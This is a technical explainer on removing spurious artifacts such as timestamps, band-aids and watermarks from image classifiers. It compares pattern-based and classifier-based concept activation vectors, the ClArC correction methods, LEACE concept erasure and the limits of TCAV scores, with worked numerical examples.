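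A real layer has hundreds of neurons, so a classifier has many more opportunities to cancel noise in this way. Pahde and colleagues also simulated a layer with 1,024 activations, only one of which carried the artifact, and added 100 unrelated signals in random directions. Unlike the SVM's direction, the pattern-CAV stayed close to the true direction however they rotated the shared noise.

Differences in scale between neurons cause a further error. Suppose the first neuron's activations are 1,000 times larger. The timestamp then moves them 1,000 times as far, but the classifier produces the same sum with a thousandth of the weight. The classifier-CAV becomes (0.001, −1), which is almost perpendicular to the artifact's direction. Pahde and colleagues prove that the weight is inversely related to the scale for logistic regression without a penalty on the weights. Rescaling the activations first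 reduces the problem, but they note that this is uncommon in practice.

### Why the samples should come from one class

In the table of 1,000 fish images from the first section, 490 of the 500 images with a timestamp show a tench, compared with 10 of the 500 without one. In a simplified model, a timestamp adds one fixed vector to the activations, and being a tench instead of another fish adds a second. The difference between the mean activations with and without a timestamp is then the timestamp vector plus 0.96 times the tench vector. A correction along this direction would target the representation of the tench almost as much as that of the timestamp.

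If all the images show tench, the tench vector is part of both means and cancels when the means are subtracted. Delzer and Bender therefore compute each CAV within a single class. They also require the images with and without the artifact to both be representative of that class, a condition that real artifacts can violate. For example, Heo and colleagues observed that benign lesions with band-aids tend to appear at a smaller scale. A CAV computed from benign lesions would therefore represent both the band-aid and some of the difference in scale.

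Using one class also leaves fewer images. Only 10 tench in the fish table have no timestamp, so a few unusual images can noticeably change the mean. The method fails if every image of one class has the artifact and no image of the other class does, because it needs images with and without the artifact in the same class. One would then have to insert the artifact with a program or, in models that process images and text together, derive the direction from a written description.

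### Comparing the CAV with inserted artifacts

To find out how accurate a CAV is, Dreyer and colleagues inserted the artifact into an image *x*, which gave a second image *x̃*, and recorded how the activations moved:

Δ**a**(*x*) = **a**(*x̃*) − **a**(*x*).

They averaged this change over all images and took the cosine between the average and the CAV, which they call the overall alignment. They tested VGG-16 with the timestamp on ImageNet photographs, the hidden message in skin images and the raised brightness in hand X-rays. The pattern-CAVs reached overall alignments above 90%, which means they were less than 26 degrees from the true direction. The classifier-CAVs, computed with an SVM and with ridge, lasso and logistic regression, stayed below 60%, or more than 53 degrees away. The results for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 were similar.

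Dreyer and colleagues also computed the cosine for each image separately and averaged the results. These averages were generally lower than the overall alignment, though the pattern-CAV often scored twice as high as the others. Some of the low values came from images that the insertion barely changed, such as a black timestamp on a dark background or added brightness in an X-ray that was already bright.

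The test favors the pattern-CAV to some extent. Because the experimenters inserted the artifacts, the images with and without them should otherwise have been much alike. The difference between their mean activations then estimates the same average change that the test treats as the truth. Real band-aids appear more often with certain kinds of lesions and photographs, so a pattern-CAV for them may be less accurate. The test's design is less likely to explain the low scores of the classifier-CAVs, since they were computed from the same favorable data.

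Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. They used skin images with timestamps, X-rays with raised brightness, and FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds. In their version of FunnyBirds, each of the ten classes has one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts are random. They measured the true direction by replacing only the defining part. The pattern-CAV had the higher alignment in every layer and on every dataset. They report the same trend for six other convolutional networks. In tests on the skin images and X-rays, it also held in the last layers of two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Rescaling the activations improved the classifier-CAVs, but their alignment remained lower.

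The classifier-CAVs were better at separating images with the artifact from those without it, as expected from how they are computed. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend them for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

Pahde and colleagues also tested the CAVs with fewer timestamped skin images and, separately, with a growing share of clean images labeled as timestamped. With fewer timestamped images, the pattern-CAV remained more accurate than the classifier-CAVs. As the share of wrong labels grew, its alignment stayed high, while the classifier-CAVs' alignment fell quickly.

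Random labeling errors do little damage to a pattern-CAV because it is a difference of means. If a random fifth of the images labeled "timestamp" don't have one, their mean moves a fifth of the way toward the clean mean, which shortens the pattern-CAV without changing its direction. Systematic errors can change the direction so that it includes skin color, for example, if the wrongly labeled images all have dark skin.

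Pahde and colleagues also tried to find the timestamp's direction without labels, using a method that splits the activations into recurring components. The best component was closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV, though not as close as the pattern-CAV. But they identified it by comparing every component with the true direction. In practice, a person would have to inspect the components one by one, and there might not be one for the artifact.

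### Why a plausible heatmap isn't enough

Many real artifacts are hard to insert convincingly, but a CAV can also be checked by eye, using an attribution map for the product **h** · **a**(*x*) instead of for a class score. The map highlights the pixels that contribute to the activations along the CAV. Dreyer and colleagues found that every type of CAV highlighted the timestamp, the hidden message and the brightness shift about equally well, even though their alignments differed greatly. The maps differed only for the shirt collars in CelebA, where those for the SVM and ridge regression sometimes included unrelated parts of the background.

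The two-number example shows how a CAV can produce a good map and still point in the wrong direction. For the classifier-CAV, the product is the first activation minus the second, which equals *t*. This depends only on the timestamp, so an accurate map would highlight only the timestamp, even though the direction is off by 45 degrees. The pattern-CAV points in exactly the right direction, but its product is *t* + *n*, so its map could also highlight fine detail elsewhere in the image. A clean map is evidence that the CAV can detect the artifact, but correcting the network requires the direction in which the artifact changes the activations.

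For a different visual check, Pahde and colleagues took the neurons with the largest weights in each CAV and looked at the image regions that most affected those neurons. For the timestamp on skin images, the pattern-CAV's main neurons responded to the timestamp, while the SVM's included several that responded to unrelated features. This check would catch the error in the two-number example, where the second neuron has a large weight but ignores timestamps. It still relies on a person's impression of a few neurons out of hundreds.

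### When a single direction is too simple

Using a CAV, even a perfectly estimated one, assumes that the artifact changes the activations of every image in the same way. The brightness shift that Dreyer and colleagues used changes even the pixels by different amounts. It moves each pixel value 30% of the way toward the maximum of 255, so a black pixel rises by 76.5 and a pixel with a value of 200 rises by 16.5. The CAV describes the average effect, which may be too strong for some images and too weak for others.

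An artifact that comes in several forms is harder to represent with a single direction. Suppose red band-aids activate one neuron, green band-aids activate another, and both colors are equally common. The pattern-CAV is then (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the direction of either color. Labeling red and green band-aids separately would fix this, but someone would first have to notice that separate labels are needed.

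Dreyer and colleagues reduce the effect of an artifact's position before computing the CAV. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, one for each part of the image, and they keep only the highest value from each grid. A timestamp in the left corner then gives much the same values as one in the right corner. Delzer and Bender compared this with averaging the grid and with leaving it unchanged, and chose among the three by validation accuracy.

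Delzer and Bender also worked with artifacts that vary by degree. The watermark on their portraits can have any opacity from 0 to 1, and they labeled it as present above 0.5, so two watermarks with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 look the same but receive opposite labels. The difference of means still points in the right direction if the activations change in proportion to the opacity, but one direction can't represent both faint and bold watermarks if they affect different neurons.

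Some researchers represent a concept as a region of the activation space instead of a single direction, as Pahde and colleagues mention. The corrections in the next two sections keep the single direction, which makes them simple to compute. They face the separate problem that an artifact's direction can overlap with those of useful features.

### Choosing the layer

How well a single direction represents an artifact depends on the layer. Early layers respond to colors and edges, and later ones to more complex patterns. A color cast may therefore be easiest to isolate near the input, while a band-aid may not have its own direction until the network has combined its edges, color and texture.

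Delzer and Bender tuned the choice of layer in a ResNet-18, whose second-to-last layer is number 12, whereas Dreyer and colleagues always used the last convolutional layer. Delzer and Bender point out that the best layer depends on the concept and the architecture, and that earlier layers may represent some concepts better. They chose the layer and the other settings by average group accuracy on the validation images, a measure that is unreliable with so few minority samples.

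Clustering attribution maps gave indirect evidence that simple artifacts are easier to isolate in earlier layers. Maps from layer 6 separated bright and dark backgrounds more clearly than maps from layer 12, but the last layers usually worked best for the more complex datasets.

Trying every layer is slow because each one needs its own CAV and its own correction. In Pahde and colleagues' experiments, one correction run with evaluation took between 20 minutes and two hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, testing all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 would take between 4 and 26 hours, before tuning anything else. Measuring the alignment in each layer is faster but requires an artifact that one can insert. Alignment alone also isn't enough to choose a layer, because the part of the network after a layer with a well-aligned CAV may be too small to learn a better decision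 rule.

### Freezing the layers up to the CAV

A CAV describes the feature extractor's activations at the time the CAV was computed. If fine-tuning changes the extractor, the same CAV may no longer represent the artifact. In the two-number example, suppose the two neurons exchange roles during fine-tuning, so that the activations become (*n*, *t* + *n*). The CAV is still (1, 0), but the first neuron no longer responds to timestamps. A head that reads only the second neuron then has no sensitivity along the CAV, even though the timestamp still fully affects its output.

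Training could easily move the timestamp to another direction, because the timestamp still helps to predict the labels in the training data and moving it avoids the correction. Dreyer and colleagues therefore freeze every layer up to and including the one where they computed the CAV and fine-tune only the head. Delzer and Bender give the same reason for freezing the earlier layers after projecting the artifact out of the activations.

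With these layers frozen, the extractor still computes the artifact exactly as before and cannot learn to represent the valid features better. Dreyer and colleagues suggest unfreezing the layers afterward and continuing to train on clean data. This requires enough images without the artifact, which were often lacking to begin with.

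## Adding or removing the artifact in the activations

With a CAV for the timestamp, one can either remove the timestamp from every image's activations or add it to all of them. Anders and colleagues proposed both corrections under the name Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. *Class Artifact Compensation*, an overview from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where most of them worked, divides the framework into three steps: identify the artifact, model it, and alter the network to compensate for it.

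The model in the second step is a function that turns the activations of a clean image into those of an image with the artifact, or the reverse. Anders and colleagues choose the function whose outputs have the smallest average squared distance to the activations of real images with the artifact. If the function can only add a fixed vector, the best vector is the pattern-CAV. But in their experiments on latent activations, they used a classifier-CAV from an SVM. They expect adding an artifact to be easier to model than removing it, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath.

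### One formula for both corrections

Let **v** be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The transformation is

**a**′ = (**I** − **vv**ᵀ)**a** + **vv**ᵀ**z**.

Here **vv**ᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies along **v**, and **I** leaves a vector unchanged. The formula replaces the part of the activations along **v** with the corresponding part of a reference point **z**, and keeps everything perpendicular to **v** the same. If an image's activations measure 7 along **v** and **z** measures 2, the result measures 2.

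In projective ClArC (P-ClArC), **z** is the mean activation of clean images, so every image ends up with the amount of timestamp typical of a clean one. In augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), **z** is the mean activation of images with the artifact.

P-ClArC works without training because the head can already classify clean images, and the transformation makes the activations of images with the artifact resemble those of clean ones. The head's weights don't change, so removing the transformation would bring the shortcut back. Anders and colleagues therefore describe P-ClArC as suppressing the artifact instead of unlearning it, and they don't expect it to improve how the network generalizes. Delzer and Bender included it in their later comparison partly because it needs little computation.

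With an unchanged head, A-ClArC would make every image seem to have a timestamp, which would raise the tench score for all of them. The head therefore has to be trained on the transformed activations with the true labels until the timestamp no longer raises the tench score. According to Dreyer and colleagues, this takes as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

The original paper is inconsistent about what happens to A-ClArC's operation after training. In the pseudocode, the operation transforms each image with a certain probability and remains in the returned network. Read literally, this means the finished network could classify the same image differently from one run to the next. But Anders and colleagues describe adding the artifact during fine-tuning, and their tests include one with no artifact added. Dreyer and colleagues also apply A-ClArC only during fine-tuning. In practice,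 then, A-ClArC changes the network's head but leaves no extra operation in place, whereas P-ClArC adds a permanent operation without changing the head.

### Projecting out the wrong direction

The two-number example from the previous section shows how much depends on the CAV. The activations were (*t* + *n*, *n*), where *t* is 1 for an image with a timestamp and *n* stands for unrelated detail. The classifier-CAV was (1, −1) and the pattern-CAV was (1, 0). The mean activation of the clean images is (3, 3).

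| Image | Original activations | After projecting out (1, −1) | After projecting out (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timestamp, *n* = 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Timestamp, *n* = 1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) |
| No timestamp, *n* = 5 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Timestamp, *n* = 5 | (6, 5) | (5.5, 5.5) | (3, 5) |

A timestamp shifts the activations by (1, 0). After P-ClArC with the classifier-CAV, it still shifts them by (0.5, 0.5). A head that uses only the first number then responds to the timestamp at half strength, and a head that adds the two numbers responds as strongly as before. With the pattern-CAV, the activations are the same with or without a timestamp, so no head can respond to it.

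The classifier-CAV's one advantage is that it leaves the clean images unchanged. Anders and colleagues assume that clean images hardly vary along **v**, which in this example is true of (1, −1) but not of (1, 0). Projecting out (1, 0) sets the first number to 3 in every image, which erases its information about *n*. Dreyer and colleagues point out that P-ClArC can even increase an image's component along the artifact's direction when that component is below average, as happens here for the clean image with *n* = 1. A later section deals with the harm to valid features and with R-ClArC, which applies the projection only under certain conditions.

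### Does the head learn to ignore an artifact that is everywhere?

A-ClArC assumes that a feature present in every image can't help predict the class, so the head will stop using it. Dreyer and colleagues object that this regularizes the network only indirectly and may remove only part of the bias. A simple calculation, which comes from neither paper, supports their objection.

Suppose a linear head computes the tench score as *r* + *us* + *b*, where *s* is the activation along **v**, *u* is its weight, *b* is the bias, and *r* is the contribution of everything else. Suppose also that *s* averages 0 in clean images and *c* in images with a timestamp, that the head initially scores clean images correctly, and that fine-tuning changes only *u* and *b*, using plain gradient descent with the same learning rate for both.

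A-ClArC sets *s* to *c* in every training image, which raises every score by *uc*. The loss then depends on *u* and *b* only through the sum *uc* + *b*, and training has to bring this sum back to the starting value of *b*. It can do so by lowering *u* to zero, which makes the head ignore timestamps, or by lowering *b* and leaving *u* unchanged, which doesn't. Both heads have exactly the same training loss.

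Gradient descent divides the correction between them. Because *u* is multiplied by *c* in the score, its gradient is *c* times that of *b*, and it moves *c* times as far. If *b* falls by *d*, then *u* falls by *cd*, and the sum falls by (1 + *c*²)*d*. This has to cancel the initial rise of *u*₀*c*, where *u*₀ is the starting weight, so *d* = *u*₀*c*/(1 + *c*²) and the weight ends at

*u* = *u*₀ / (1 + *c*²).

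The head keeps 20% of its sensitivity to the timestamp when *c* = 2 and 80% when *c* = 0.5. If *u*₀ = 1 and *c* = 2, the final weight is 0.2 and the bias falls by 0.4. Images with a timestamp get the right score, but clean images score 0.4 too low once A-ClArC's operation is removed.

Longer training doesn't help, because the gradient is zero once the sum is right. The result also depends on technical choices unrelated to the artifact. Multiplying all activations by ten makes *c* ten times larger, so almost no sensitivity remains. The Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, would move *u* and *b* by about the same distance and leave 1/(1 + *c*) of the sensitivity, or 33% for *c* = 2. In a real head, weights on other activations can also make part of the correction.

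If only some of the images are transformed, *s* still varies and the loss can distinguish *u* from *b*. But the timestamp may still predict the class, in which case the head can reduce the loss by using it. In the fish table from the first section, transforming a random half of the 1,000 images gives 750 with a timestamp, of which 495 (66%) are tench, and 250 without one, of which only 5 (2%) are tench.

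A better option, which Anders and colleagues mention, is to transform just enough images that the artifact appears in the same share of every class. In the fish table, this means transforming 480 of the 490 images of other fish that have no timestamp. Both classes then have 490 images with a timestamp and 10 without, so the timestamp no longer predicts the class. The weakness is that only the 20 images without a timestamp push the head to lower *u* instead of *b*.

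Dreyer and colleagues found that A-ClArC usually left part of the sensitivity in place, which agrees with the calculation. They measured sensitivity by computing the gradient of the output along the CAV and averaging its size over images with the artifact. The table gives this value after A-ClArC as a percentage of the value after the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Network | Brightness in hand X-rays | Hidden message in skin images |
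|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 56% | 58% |
| ResNet-18 | 12% | 22% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58% | 20% |

For VGG-16, the value was 44% for the timestamp on ImageNet and 103% for the shirt collars in CelebA, where A-ClArC did not reduce the sensitivity. These heads are nonlinear and all their weights could change, so the figures don't test the formula.

### The original experiments

Either correction is hard to evaluate when the artifact occurs naturally. The artifact helps the network classify ordinary test images, so a successful correction should lower the measured accuracy, but so would one that merely disrupts the network. Anders and colleagues therefore also tested with the artifact added to every image.

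Their clearest result comes from handwritten digits. They colored 20% of the training images of one digit, left all other images white, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. The networks scored about 99% on test images with the same coloring, but when every test image had the color, some fell to about 10%, which is chance level. After ten more passes through training data with 20% of every digit's images colored, all the networks came close to their ordinary accuracy. This confirms that balanced counterexamples work, but because the researchers edited the images and not the activations, it doesn't test whether a CAV can replace them.

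The ImageNet experiment compared a VGG-16 fine-tuned for ten passes on 100 of the classes with a control network that had the same fine-tuning without the added artifact. In the first test, the artifacts were pasted into the images. With a jigsaw pattern over every validation image, the control network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network scored about 50%. Chinese characters from photographs of cartons also reduced accuracy clearly less after the correction. A watermark from images of garbage trucks barely affected either network, so there was little to correct.

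They then ran A-ClArC on the latent activations. This version was milder than the formula suggests, since it changed the activations only half the time, by mixing them with the CAV in equal parts. On unmodified images, the corrected networks were as accurate as the controls. When they added the CAV to the activations of every validation image, the corrected networks did far better than the controls for all four artifacts they examined. Attribution maps suggested that the correction had affected the intended feature in three of the four cases. The exception was a colored pattern on ocarinas, a kind of small flute, perhaps because the pattern varied too much between images for one CAV to represent.

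Anders and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test with added CAVs, which uses the same vector as the correction. The problem is most serious for P-ClArC, which deletes whatever lies along **v**, including the vector the test has just added, even if that vector has nothing to do with the artifact.

Their skin-lesion results show this. They trained a VGG-16 on ISIC 2019, where colorful band-aids appear only next to benign moles. The network reached 82.15% test accuracy. The table gives the mean probability it assigned to the correct class, which was 0.97 for unmodified images.

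| Layer of the CAV | CAV added | CAV added, then P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

At layer 4, adding the CAV raised the probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94, as expected of a band-aid direction. At the input layer, adding the CAV lowered the probability to zero, so the CAV from that layer can't represent the band-aid as the network uses it. P-ClArC still repaired most of the damage at that layer. These figures also come from the training images, because the official test set had no labels.

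Attribution maps for real band-aids are better evidence, though Anders and colleagues show only three images. With P-ClArC at layer 10, the band-aids became less important and the moles more important. At layer 4, the moles often became less important too. For the digits, they tested P-ClArC with real colors instead of added CAVs. P-ClArC made the networks more accurate on colored images, whereas projecting out random directions made them much less accurate. So the benefit came from the direction of the CAV, at least for a simple artifact.

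The hardest case was Adience, a collection of face photographs. The network classified gender with 94.02% accuracy and treated shirt collars as a sign that the person was a man. The researchers computed the collar's CAV from images of men only, since few women in the collection wear collars. P-ClArC at layer 10 changed the predictions as follows.

| Class | Wrong predictions that became correct | Correct predictions that became wrong |
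|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Women | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy fell because the network had made far more correct predictions than wrong ones. Part of that drop might come from ignoring collars, which do predict gender in this collection. But the attribution maps show that the CAV also captured visible ears, and in images of women the correction sometimes acted on the shape of long hair or a pearl necklace. A CAV computed within one class may therefore fit the other classes poorly.

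### Erasing a concept from language representations

Researchers who work on language models study the same projection under the name concept erasure, for example to stop a classifier from using gender. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves exactly what such a projection can guarantee. It calls a representation *linearly guarded* if no linear classifier can predict the concept from it better than a constant guess under any convex loss, including cross-entropy. This holds if and only if samples with and without the concept have the same mean representation.

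A projection therefore has to remove the difference between the two means. Projecting out the pattern-CAV does this by definition for the samples used to compute it, but projecting out the classifier-CAV generally doesn't. In the two-number example, the means after projecting out (1, −1) are (3, 3) without a timestamp and (3.5, 3.5) with one, so a new linear classifier can still detect the timestamp.

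An older erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, deals with such leftovers by training a new classifier after each projection and projecting again. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part-of-speech information from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

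LEACE achieves linear guardedness with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

**a**′ = **a** − (**w** · (**a** − **ā**)) **h**,

where **ā** is the mean of all activations, **h** is the pattern-CAV, and **w** contains the weights of a least-squares classifier, scaled so that **w** · **h** = 1. The classifier's direction measures how much of the artifact an image contains, and the pattern-CAV determines where to subtract it. In the two-number example, **w** is (1, −1) and **h** is (1, 0), and every image ends up at (*n* + 0.5, *n*). The timestamp is gone, and both numbers still contain *n*. P-ClArC uses one vector for both jobs, so in this example it has to leave some of the timestamp or lose some of the detail.

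The difference can be large. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, and measured how many bits per byte it then needed to predict text. The figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that has the same guarantee but ignores correlations between activations. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A drawback of LEACE for image networks with few labeled samples is that **w** depends on how all the activations vary together, so a layer of 512 neurons requires estimating more than 130,000 variances and covariances.

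Linear guardedness is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank samples by the concept when the means are equal. Suppose every clean image scores 0, while nine in ten timestamped images score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen timestamped image scores lower than a clean one 90% of the time.

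The guarantee also does not apply within each class. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured the gap between genders in how often the classifier recognized the profession, combined over all professions. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158. Fine-tuning the head after P-ClArC could similarly restore its reliance on the artifact, because the head can learn to use any traces the projection left.

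A nonlinear head can find traces of the artifact that a linear classifier misses. Suppose that white timestamps raise a neuron's activation by 1, black ones lower it by 1, and both are equally common. The neuron's mean is then the same with and without a timestamp, so the pattern-CAV gives it no weight and the projection doesn't change it. This neuron doesn't help a linear classifier detect timestamps, but a head with one more layer can compute the absolute value of the change and detect them perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can reliably hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

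## Penalizing the output's sensitivity to the artifact

P-ClArC and A-ClArC change the activations, but neither guarantees that the head stops responding to the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues introduced Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which measures this response as the rate at which the head's output changes along the artifact's CAV, and fine-tunes the head until that rate is close to zero.

For a network with one output, the penalty for an image *x* is

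*P*(*x*) = (∇head(**a**(*x*)) · **h**)²,

where **h** is the CAV and ∇head is the gradient of the output with respect to the latent activations. Fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy plus λ times this penalty. The expression inside the brackets is a slope. Moving the activations from **a** to **a** + ε**h**, for a small ε, changes the output by about ε times the slope. Squaring makes increases and decreases count equally.

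The input-gradient penalty RRR has the same form but covers every pixel inside a mask. RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity only along **h**, so in a layer with 512 activations the head can still respond freely along the 511 directions perpendicular to **h**.

The penalty also prevents a workaround that A-ClArC allowed. In the earlier calculation, a linear head computed the tench score as *r* + *us* + *b* and could compensate for an added artifact by lowering the bias *b* instead of the artifact's weight *u*. Here the slope is *u* and the penalty is λ*u*², so changing *b* doesn't reduce the penalty. But the artifact still predicts the label in the training data, so raising *u* lowers the cross-entropy. If the cross-entropy falls by *g* for each unit of *u*, the total loss is lowest at *u* = *g*/(2λ). With *g* = 0.2, the remaining weight is 0.1 for λ = 1 and 0.001 for λ = 100. A larger λ leaves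 less of the shortcut, but no finite λ removes it entirely.

### Correcting one class or all of them

A network with many classes has one score per class, and each score has its own slope along the CAV. Dreyer and colleagues combine the scores with a vector **m** that has one entry per class:

*P*(*x*) = (∇[**m** · head(**a**(*x*))] · **h**)².

Setting the tench class's entry to 1 and all others to 0 corrects only that class, so the network can still use features related to the timestamp to recognize a digital clock.

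Setting every entry to 1 includes all classes in the penalty, but their slopes can cancel. If a timestamp raises the tench score with a slope of 3 and lowers another score with a slope of −3, the sum is zero and so is the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each entry to 1 or −1 at random for every image. The two signs match in half of the draws, which gives a penalty of 0, and differ in the other half, which gives 36. The average is 18, or 3² + (−3)². For any number of classes, the average penalty is the sum of the squared slopes, because the cross terms average to zero. Random signs penalize the squared slopes of all 1,000 ImageNet classes with one backward pass per image instead of 1,000.

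### The fine-tuning procedure

The procedure starts by computing a CAV from images of the affected class, with and without the artifact. It then freezes all layers up to the CAV's layer so that the CAV keeps its meaning. For each batch, the network computes its predictions and the cross-entropy. A partial backward pass, from the scores to the CAV's layer, gives the slopes and the penalty. A second backward pass differentiates the total loss with respect to the head's weights and updates them. The finished network has the same structure as before and needs neither the CAV nor artifact labels to classify new images.

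Dreyer and colleagues ran this for ten passes through the training data, mostly with a learning rate of 0.0001. They tried values of λ from 50 to 10¹² and chose the best one on validation images. For the brightened X-rays, the best value was 10⁸ for VGG-16 and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0. These values can't be compared between networks because the penalty depends on the scale of the activations and the CAV. For example, doubling only the length of **h** quadruples the penalty. Delzer and Bender instead decided when to stop training by monitoring average group accuracy on the validation images, which requires at least a few samples from every group.

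### Penalizing the wrong direction

In the two-number example, the activations are (*t* + *n*, *n*), where *t* is 1 for an image with a timestamp and *n* stands for unrelated detail. A linear head with weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) outputs *w*₁(*t* + *n*) + *w*₂*n*, so a timestamp raises the output by *w*₁.

With the classifier-CAV, (1, −1), the penalty is (*w*₁ − *w*₂)². It is zero for the weights (1, 1), although the output is then *t* + 2*n* and still contains the timestamp at full strength. If the head starts at (2, 0), the penalty lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount until both equal 1. This halves the response to the timestamp, and after that the penalty has no further effect. Minimizing the cross-entropy can then raise both weights to 2, which restores the original response to the timestamp while the penalty stays at zero.

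With the pattern-CAV, (1, 0), the penalty is *w*₁², which is zero only when the first weight is zero. The head can still read *n* from the second activation.

If a linear head's slope along the CAV is exactly zero, projecting out the CAV doesn't change the output, apart from a constant that the bias can absorb. RR-ClArC with a very large λ therefore amounts to P-ClArC followed by retraining the head. The two methods differ when λ is moderate, when only some classes are corrected, or when the head is not linear.

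### The TCAV score counts only signs

To check a correction, Dreyer and colleagues use the TCAV score, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim and colleagues introduced together with CAVs. It is the share of images with the artifact for which the slope along the CAV is positive:

TCAV = (number of artifact images with ∇head(**a**) · **h** > 0) / (number of artifact images).

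A score near 1 means more of the artifact almost always raises the output, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. The target is 0.5, on the assumption that the remaining slopes in a network that ignores the artifact are random, so half are positive.

The score doesn't measure the size of the slopes. A network with slopes of +100 for half of the images and −100 for the other half scores a perfect 0.5, while one with a slope of 0.0001 for every image scores 1. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the average size of the slopes. The table gives that average as a percentage of its value in the uncorrected network.

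| Network and artifact | Correction | TCAV score | Sensitivity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, shirt collar | RRR | 0.50 | 74% |
| VGG-16, timestamp | A-ClArC | 0.49 | 44% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | RR-ClArC | 0.39 | 2% |
| ResNet-18, hidden message | RR-ClArC | 0.76 | 1% |

The first two corrections look nearly perfect by TCAV alone and the last one looks poor, even though the last one removed almost all of the sensitivity. RR-ClArC left the smallest average slope in 11 of the 12 combinations of artifact and network, as expected, because it penalizes that slope.

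A linear head also can't reach the target of 0.5, because its slope is the same for every image and so its score can only be 0 or 1. This may be why the uncorrected ResNet-18, which has little more than one linear layer after its last convolution, scored 1 for three of the four artifacts. A perfectly corrected linear head would score 0, because its slope would be exactly zero, which doesn't count as positive.

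The score also depends on the CAV. Pahde and colleagues built a two-number classifier that ignores the artifact by design, so its slope should be zero. The measured slope was zero with the pattern-CAV, but with the classifier-CAV it was positive or negative depending on the direction of the unrelated noise. They also tested three networks trained on FunnyBirds. These networks have to rely on each class's defining part, so their scores should be far from 0.5. The pattern-CAV scores were as far from 0.5 as possible for all three, while the classifier-CAVs understated the reliance of VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0.

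### A flat slope with the shortcut intact

RR-ClArC assumes that a head doesn't use the artifact if its output has zero gradient along the artifact's direction. This is true of a linear head, but a nonlinear head can have zero gradient in that direction at every training image and still depend on the artifact, just as a network can have zero gradient at a timestamp's pixels and still use the timestamp.

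Let *s* be the strength of the artifact in the activations, with *s* = 0 for every clean image and *s* = 1 for every image with a timestamp. Suppose the tench score contains the term

20 · max(0, *s* − 0.25) − 20 · max(0, *s* − 0.75).

Two ordinary neurons can compute this. The term is 0 up to *s* = 0.25, rises with a slope of 20, and stays at 10 from *s* = 0.75 onward. The slope is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero for every image, whatever the value of λ. But a timestamp still raises the score by 10, which in a two-class network can raise the probability of tench from 1% to 99.6%. Small changes to the two neurons' weights leave the penalty at zero, so it doesn't push fine-tuning to remove the term, and minimizing the cross-entropy tends to preserve it because timestamps predict the label. The average slope wouldn't reveal the problem either.

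The example works only if no images fall between the two flat parts. Suppose instead that the artifact's strength varies, with a share *p* of the images per unit of *s*. A rise of 10 over a width δ has a slope of 10/δ and affects a share *p*δ of the images, so it adds *p*δ(10/δ)² = 100*p*/δ to the average penalty. A steeper rise therefore increases the penalty, and the penalty can miss a shortcut only if the rise falls in a gap that contains almost no images. Such gaps are more likely for a timestamp, which is either present or absent, than for a watermark whose opacity varies continuously, as in Delzer and Bender's portraits.

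Exposing a hidden shortcut requires a change as large as the artifact, such as pasting the timestamp into clean images and comparing the predictions. Biased test accuracy applies this check to a whole test set. Dreyer and colleagues' results show that the slope can disagree with this check. In VGG-16, RR-ClArC left only 3% of the sensitivity to the hidden message in skin images, but the network still classified just 57.0% of images with the message correctly, compared with 74.3% of clean images. In EfficientNet-B0, the average slope for shirt collars fell to 0.00, but collars still received 21.3% of the attribution, down from 26.1%.

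Besides a flat head, another possible explanation is that the CAV misses part of the artifact or fits some images poorly. One could separate these causes by adding the full vector **h** to the activations of clean images. If the output changes even though the slope is zero, the head has a step that the slope doesn't capture. If the output changes only when the artifact is in the image, the CAV is incomplete. Dreyer and colleagues did not run this comparison. ResNet-18 has a nearly linear head with less room for such a step, and its gap between clean and biased accuracy for the hidden message was smaller, at 7.3 points. But it also started from a smaller gap, so this is weak evidence for the flat-head explanation.

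To deal with flat spots in pixel space, Ghitu and colleagues penalize the largest gradient within a certain distance. Similarly, one could measure the slope here at a random point between **a** and **a** + **h** instead of only at **a**. The average squared slope along this path is never smaller than the square of the total change in the output. In the example, half of the path has a slope of 20, so the average squared slope is 200, while the squared change is 100. A small average penalty would therefore guarantee that adding the full vector changes the output only slightly. This penalty would not correct an inaccurate CAV, and some points on the path may not resemble any real image.

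### Which CAV, and how strong a penalty

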